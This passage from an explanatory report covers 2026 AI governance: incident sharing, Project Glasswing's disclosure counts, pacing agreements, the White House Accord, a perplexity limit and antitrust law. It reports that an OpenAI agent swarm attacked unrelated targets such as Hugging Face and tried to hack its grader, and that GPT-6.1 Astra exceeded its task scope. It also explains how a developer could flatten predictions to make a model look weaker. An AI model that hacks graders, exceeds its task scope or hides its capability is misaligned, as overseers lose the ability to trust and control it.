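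The Forum wants such reporting duties to cover a narrow, precise set of events, with near misses left to voluntary sharing. It argues that a broad definition would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts of what went wrong. Associations from energy, finance, healthcare and technology have made similar complaints. In a joint letter covered in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026), they said that overlapping rules on reporting cyber incidents strain security teams, and they asked federal agencies to agree on deadlines, definitions and formats.

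The point about volume is sound, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and the Forum also wants them to help write the definitions. If companies report near misses only through a private channel, regulators cannot see a dangerous pattern building up before the first serious accident.

### What pooled incident data can reveal

The airline industry learned from an accident why companies should share incident information. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

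The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and near misses. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert whoever can correct a hazard and put reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

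Pooling incident reports helps most with rare events. Suppose a dangerous type of failure happens on average once a year at each of six AI companies, and an investigator needs three cases to recognise a pattern. If the cases are independent, an investigator who sees only one company's cases has an 8% chance of seeing three or more within a year, compared with 94% for one who sees all six companies' cases. This assumes the companies describe the failure similarly enough for the investigator to match the cases.

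Pooled data can also show whether a failure affects one model or many. A company that sees its AI agent delete files without permission will look for the cause in its own training. If five other companies report the same behaviour, the cause may be a shared tool or a common training method.

Unlike NASA's channel, the Forum's takes information only from companies and shares it only with members. An engineer therefore cannot use it to report a near miss that their employer has kept quiet, and a hospital that runs members' models cannot use it to look up how similar systems have failed. Secrecy makes sense for a working jailbreak, which a reader could use the same day, but less so for an anonymized account of an agent that exceeded its instructions.

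The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can check its entries, but they come largely from press reports, so they rarely include near misses inside AI developers. Neither this database nor NASA's can show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may mean that people are making more mistakes or that they have become more willing to report them.

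### Project Glasswing

Members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, share access to a tool for finding software flaws. The coalition had about 50 partners in its first weeks and has since grown. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the coalition with another programme and created three tiers of access.

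Partners who scan their own software can fix what they find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Outsiders cannot check most such results, because companies often fix their own products without announcing each flaw.

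Open-source software is easier to follow but harder to fix. Anyone may use and modify it, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scans the code and sends many of the possible flaws it finds to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce them. Flaws that pass this check are reported privately to the maintainers, who usually have 90 days to release a fix before Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic also sends some reports without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers have asked for all the findings.

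Two counts of fixed flaws seem to conflict. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws marked fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On its dashboard for the same day, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%.

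The counts differ because Garrity counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs, although Anthropic has an interest in the result. So does VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. On either count, at least seven in eight reported flaws had no fix.

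The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and November, which suggests that repairs had nearly stopped. But Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Repairs continued, but more slowly than new reports arrived. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. By November, the share with a fix had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Many of the newer reports were probably still within their 90 days.

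Maintainers' time is the main constraint. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Incorrect reports also take up their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic reports a much higher confirmation rate, with outside firms confirming 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only 17% of all findings, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

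Severity ratings cause a similar problem. Among flaws for which ratings from both Claude and the maintainers were available in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. When nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings give volunteers little help in deciding which reports to handle first.

Anthropic responded to its own shortage of reviewers partly by leaving the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, and said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. By 2 November its count of reports sent directly had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings duplicated others, and it stopped counting those and some that it had withdrawn, although maintainers had already received them.

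Cornelißen also runs a much smaller scanning project, which checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. Maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The figure is Cornelißen's own, and the projects scanned may be easier cases, but it fits the view that further fixes depend more on careful reports and paid maintainers than on more discoveries. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports.

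VulnCheck also noted that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. The low number is weak evidence that the discoveries were unimportant, because finding a flaw early is meant to keep attackers from using it. It also does not show that the discoveries prevented attacks, since most flaws are never exploited.

Glasswing is still much easier to evaluate than the Forum's channel, though both handle dangerous secrets. Before revealing a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the text of its record of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the record, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. Critics such as Garrity can count entries and catch discrepancies, though the method cannot prove that a flaw is real or that the ledger is complete.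 The Forum could record its members' warnings in the same way.

### Common tests and a planned standards authority

Companies can also share ways of measuring safety. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark tests a model with thousands of prompts from twelve categories of hazard, and MLCommons grades the answers on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. Customers can compare the published grades, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve. That first version tested single replies, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent over several hours.

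Three of the Forum's founders are planning a body that might be able to force developers to correct faults, which neither a benchmark nor a sharing agreement can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) named the body and reported that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

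The comparison with FINRA overstates how much power an AI authority without legal backing would have. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also supervises FINRA. The AI authority would have only the powers its members gave it, and a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

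## Agreements between developers to slow down or limit AI

Pacing means deliberately slowing or limiting the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. It requires sacrifices such as stopping work on a developer's best model. A developer that joined the planned standards authority would be most tempted to leave if a ruling required this. By early December 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had endorsed pacing, and six American companies had signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. But no two rivals had publicly agreed on a slower pace, a limit on capability or the terms of a pause.

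### The parts of an agreement

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to stop building models that are better at hacking until safeguards catch up. Their agreement needs six parts:

- Trigger: the event that starts the restraint, such as a model breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.
- Measure: the way to establish that it has happened, for example success in at least five of ten attempts on a simulated network.
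- Restraint: what the companies then stop doing, such as training any larger model.
- Check on compliance: outside inspectors who read the logs of each company's data centres.
- Condition for resuming: safeguards that withstand two months of attacks by hired testers.
- Adjudicator: a panel that settles disputes, such as whether an attempt counts if the simulation crashed halfway.

If a company cannot tell when a pause will end, it cannot estimate the cost and will probably refuse to sign. Without an adjudicator, each company will interpret borderline results in its own favour. Its rivals then cannot tell a breach from an honest disagreement, so the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated game becomes much weaker.

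Even with a precise measure, test results vary by chance. A model that succeeds half the time has a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts. If its developer runs the test three times and reports only the worst result, the chance of reporting fewer than five successes rises from 38% to 76%. The agreement therefore has to specify who runs the test and how often, as well as the passing score.

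### Pausing after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how such an agreement might work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a Google model failed, for instance by giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, Google would pause certain research and development. The other developers would be told and would pause related work. Researchers would then study the capability and take precautions, and companies would resume only when they met set safety thresholds.

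Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the pause, which differ mainly in who enforces it. In the loosest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, the developers sign an agreement with each other. In the third, the developers all use the same auditor, who tests their models and tells them to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

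The shared auditor makes a breach more likely to be detected than under a plain agreement, and it reduces how much rivals need to tell each other directly. The second advantage matters because Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as a major obstacle to the scheme.

Coordination also changes a company's incentive to test. A company that pauses alone for three months loses three months of its lead, so it has reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities that would require a pause. If its rivals pause too, it loses revenue but keeps its place, so it has less reason to avoid honest testing.

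How well the scheme protects a company that tests honestly depends on what counts as related work. If a rival three months behind may continue until its own model fails, it can catch up during the pause, and the honest company loses its lead anyway. If everyone has to stop at once, the rival must halt work over a danger it has not yet created, and may leave the agreement. Alaga and Schuett's scheme provides for all six parts, but the companies would still have to define related work and choose the tests and thresholds.

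The trigger is also too narrow for the events of 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, a behavioural fault that a test of dangerous capabilities could have missed. When OpenAI held the model back, no other company had any duty to slow down.

### How companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

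Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that protects its weights well but does not disclose this can score zero. For a pacing agreement, though, undisclosed compliance is nearly as bad as none, since a rival will not hold back if it cannot see that others are doing so.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a pause. Each company promised to publish a safety policy with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Four more companies signed later. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies, so eight of the 20 signatories had not published the policy they promised. The eight included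 Zhipu, which later released GLM-5.3.

Companies can also change their published policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This is how a company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave, which is a reason to expect more from joint promises than from separate ones.

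### The calls for pacing in 2026

The Anthropic Institute, which publishes Anthropic's research on AI's effects on society, offered a pause on condition that other developers paused too. A developer making such an offer does not have to slow down until others accept, and no developer can safely accept without a way to verify that the others have stopped.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

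On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies have to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

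Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
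2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals, so the compliance check is the most definite part of the plan. The outline of the second step does not specify a pace, how to measure it or who would rule on disputes. The word "unchecked" also makes the restraint ambiguous. It could mean a speed limit, or that a company may go as fast as it likes as long as evaluators confirm that its safeguards are keeping up. Amodei's remark that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress is consistent with both readings.

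The replies came within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Outsiders can later check whether it does. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

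Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The September calls have since led to an antitrust case, the Buist lawsuit, and a request for an exemption. Government support is also slow to arrive. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

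### Whether pacing serves the company that proposes it

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry bends public rules to its own benefit. Trent revived the charge after Amodei's essay, saying that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

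Pacing protects the leader if it limits the rate of progress, as Amodei's limit does, but a fixed ceiling on capability lets the company behind close the gap. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI. If both companies halve their speed, Anthropic stays ahead, and OpenAI needs six months instead of three to reach Anthropic's current level. If both have to stop at a fixed level of capability, OpenAI catches up three months after Anthropic gets there.

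This makes Sacks's charge plausible but does not prove it. Altman and Musk both endorsed a proposal that would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, which is odd if its main purpose is to hold them back, though they gave up little by endorsing it. Anthropic also brought in the evaluators unilaterally, and it is hard to see how that shuts out a competitor. A requirement that every developer pay for such a team would be more worrying, because small companies would find the cost hardest to bear. The size threshold for the requirement would then be a better test of capture than anyone's motives.

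### Developers outside the agreement

President Trump rejected pacing within days. According to Grech, he said it would give China a competitive advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech noted three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

The conspiracy charge needs no answer, but the point about China is serious. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the leading closed models. Suppose the American leaders are twelve months from a dangerous level of capability at their present speed. If they halve their speed, they will reach it in 24 months, which gives them the extra year that Amodei wants. But a Chinese developer that starts three months behind and continues at the original speed will take the lead after month six and reach the dangerous level in month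 15. The slowdown will then have delayed that capability by three months instead of twelve. If the gap is six months, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for cyber ability, the delay is six months and the Chinese developer takes the lead after a year.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide more time without sacrificing the American lead. That would work only if Chinese developers slowed down when American ones did. They might, if a shortage of advanced chips holds them back or if their progress depends heavily on copying American models, which remains unknown. A short agreement puts the lead at much less risk than a long one. American companies could halve their speed for three months and still be a month and a half ahead at the end.

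The alternative is to include China. Its government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which suggests some willingness to negotiate about AI, though the plan was more about shared standards and access to the technology than limits on capability. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, so Amodei's third step is blocked for now.

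### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main American AI companies and published a document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the document's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

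Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises four kinds of obligation that the companies took on. They will have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. They will give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or entering systems they should not. Outside parties will assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review internal reports on them.

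These obligations provide a check on compliance but set almost no requirements about pace. Duball's summary includes no limit on capability or speed, no event that would start a pause and no condition for ending one. A company could double its rate of progress and still meet all four obligations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." After the meeting, Amodei said that ways of addressing AI's risks were "still under discussion".

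The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the earlier condition for compliance, *q* × *F* > *G*, the assessments may raise the chance of detection, *q*, but the penalty, *F*, is little more than embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads consumers by breaking a public promise. Duball noted that Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

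Each company also decides how demanding its own obligations are. Wheeler (2026), who once chaired the US telecommunications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her question could still be valid.

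A New York Times report from the same day, which Duball cites, illustrates the problem with relying on internal controls. It said that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face incident, and that the company had ignored them. Whether the accord would have helped depends on whether the board committee or the outside assessors would have heard those concerns.

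The accord has some value for a later agreement. It includes xAI, which does not take part in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings. If the companies later accept a limit on capability, outside assessors and board committees could verify compliance. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the signatories left open the possibility of writing it into law.

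### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a definite restraint. Under the proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

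Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and, before each piece, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a passage has four pieces, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because better models have lower perplexity, the agreement would set a minimum perplexity, and no model could go below it without proof of safeguards.

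Perplexity takes little computation to measure, gives a single number and does not run into a maximum score as ordinary tests do. Companies can also forecast it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 11% each time the computing power used efficiently in training rose tenfold. At that rate, a tenfold increase would lower a perplexity of 7.4 to about 5.9. A developer could therefore estimate before an expensive training run whether the model would cross a perplexity limit, much more reliably than it could forecast results on a test of hacking or virology.

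Perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people, however. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predict text worse than even fairly small language models of that time, although those models could not do most office jobs. A limit based on how far a model outperforms people on perplexity would have to start from a point that AI passed years ago, and the companies would need another reason to choose a particular figure.

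Developers would also have to agree on how to calculate perplexity. Models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a whole passage the same probability, 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, but one divides it into 250 pieces and the other into 200. Their perplexities are 4 and 5.7, although they predict the passage equally well. Averaging over characters instead of pieces solves this. Agreeing on which passages to test is harder, because a model can be mediocre at predicting news articles and excellent at predicting computer code.

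### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

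Such a limit is easy to game because a company under it wants its model to look weak. Suppose a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 80%, which makes its perplexity 1.25. The company could flatten the model's predictions so that the correct piece gets only 50%, which raises the perplexity to 2. The correct piece is still the most likely one, so anybody who always takes the model's top choice gets the same text as before. Evaluators could prevent this trick by running the test themselves on the original model. They would find it harder to notice that a company had left certain kinds of text out of the training data to keep the perplexity high.

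Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more damaging, because it applies even to honest companies. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which directly lowers its perplexity. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem. This can make the model far more capable while its perplexity on ordinary text stays the same or gets slightly worse. If an agreement limits only perplexity, companies will put their computing power into reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat when cheating earns the reward, and the swarm in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack its grader. The limit could therefore increase the kind of behaviour that led Amodei to call for pacing.

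A model's perplexity is also the same whether one copy is running or a thousand are working together. Limiting perplexity would therefore do little about swarms unless the agreement also covered how companies use their models.

Both companies' positions fit their commercial interests. OpenAI proposed a ceiling, which would help a company that is behind, and Anthropic, which Karpf had described in September as the leader, criticised how it would be measured. But Kaplan's technical objections are sound regardless, and the two sides have similar aims. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July statement asking for tools to pace AI development. A workable limit would probably combine perplexity, measured by outsiders before reinforcement learning begins, with a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning and tests of the finished model on dangerous tasks. Each addition would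 make the limit harder to evade but would also require companies to open more of their training to outsiders.

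## Competition law and agreements on safety

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to limit AI development, the agreement might be illegal even if they could all measure and verify the limit. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is an agreement to compete less on how fast their models improve. Rivals may lawfully work together in many other ways, so the legal risk of safety cooperation depends on what the companies promise each other.

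### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so it did not apply when OpenAI decided alone to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It would have applied if OpenAI had first agreed with Google that both would hold back their next models. States have also used section 1 against investors who act together.

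Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, and such a case can take years. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

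Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement. These are illegal per se, and a judge will not hear any justification for them. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* If three bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, the agreement is illegal even if they had a good reason. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

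### Why safety is a weak defence

The companies would want to argue that their pause protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger public safety. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so under the rule of reason a judge may ask how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition itself is too dangerous.

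Companies can still make some safety arguments under this ruling because those arguments are about competition. For example, if hospitals refuse to buy AI systems because they cannot tell which developers have tested them properly, a common test would bring in new customers, which helps competition. The argument is much weaker if the danger is to outsiders, such as the victims of a virus made with a model's help, because protecting them does not make any market more competitive. The defence therefore works better in something like the stag hunt, where customers already punish unsafe developers, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where companies most need a binding agreement.

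Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to decide before any court has ruled. A successful plaintiff receives three times the loss, and each participant can be liable for the whole sum. If 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreement made the service 10% less valuable for a year, their loss is $480 million, or $1.44 billion after trebling. A 5% chance of losing such a case has an expected cost of $72 million, before legal fees.

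### From sharing warnings to agreeing a pause

Sharing information about vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk, because a company that warns a rival about a jailbreak goes on selling the same products at the same prices. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. The risk rises if companies also reveal prices or launch dates, or agree on a joint response. OpenAI can fairly safely tell Anthropic that a customer is copying OpenAI's model, but if both then agree to refuse that customer, a court might treat that as a boycott. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing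 how to identify copying, and had not discussed how to counter it.

Setting a common standard is riskier because companies can use it to shut out competitors. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipes, which a fire-safety association was about to approve. They recruited 230 new members to vote at the association's annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said plastic pipes were a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt the companies from antitrust liability. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could face antitrust liability too if it adopted a rule that no open-weight model could meet and gave open-weight developers no vote. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason, so a body with fair procedures and good technical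 evidence has a reasonable defence.

In the version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme with a common auditor, each developer contracts separately with the auditor and makes no promise to its rivals. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among companies that had each dealt separately with the same party. A cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Court did not require proof that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew that the others had received the proposal and each went along with it. An auditor could lower the risk by letting a failed test bind only the company that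 failed, but this would remove the main benefit of coordination, because that company would again pause alone.

A formal agreement to pause carries the highest risk, since a court might treat it as illegal per se. Felstead also notes that the features that make a pause effective, which are commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defectors, are evidence that an agreement exists and of what its terms are. If companies wrote down all six parts of a pacing agreement, from the trigger to the adjudicator, a plaintiff could use the contract to prove the agreement and the inspectors' reports to show that the companies had carried it out. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer vague public statements, which give rivals little reason to trust each other.

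### Buist v. Anthropic

Even vague public statements have led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four developers publicly endorsed pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (earlier called xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

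Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead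 without one as proof of intent.

They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and they have little need to, because under *Professional Engineers* sincere concern about safety is not a defence.

Interstate Circuit helps the plaintiffs because it shows that rivals can form a conspiracy by knowingly going along with the same proposal. But the distributors in that case were offered specific terms, and Amodei's essay set none for a slowdown. The September statements are too vague to hold rivals to a slowdown, which also makes them weak evidence of a conspiracy. Lehane's remark about joint work is more concrete, but he made it on the day OpenAI confirmed plans for a standards authority, so the work may have been about standards rather than pace. The companies can also point out that asking the government for a waiver is lawful, since courts do not treat petitions to government as antitrust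 violations.

The plaintiffs' other difficulty is proving harm. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but they sued less than a week after the alleged agreement. To win damages, they must show that they have already suffered a loss and estimate its size, which means working out how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement. OpenAI's later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra does little to help them, because OpenAI said the decision was based on its own test results. The claim for an injunction is easier to support because it requires only the threat of a loss.

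The available news coverage dates from the days after the filing, before the companies had answered or a judge had ruled. Defendants in such a case usually first ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make an agreement plausible. If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including whatever the companies wrote to each other about safety. The lawsuit could therefore discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose.

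### The request for an exemption

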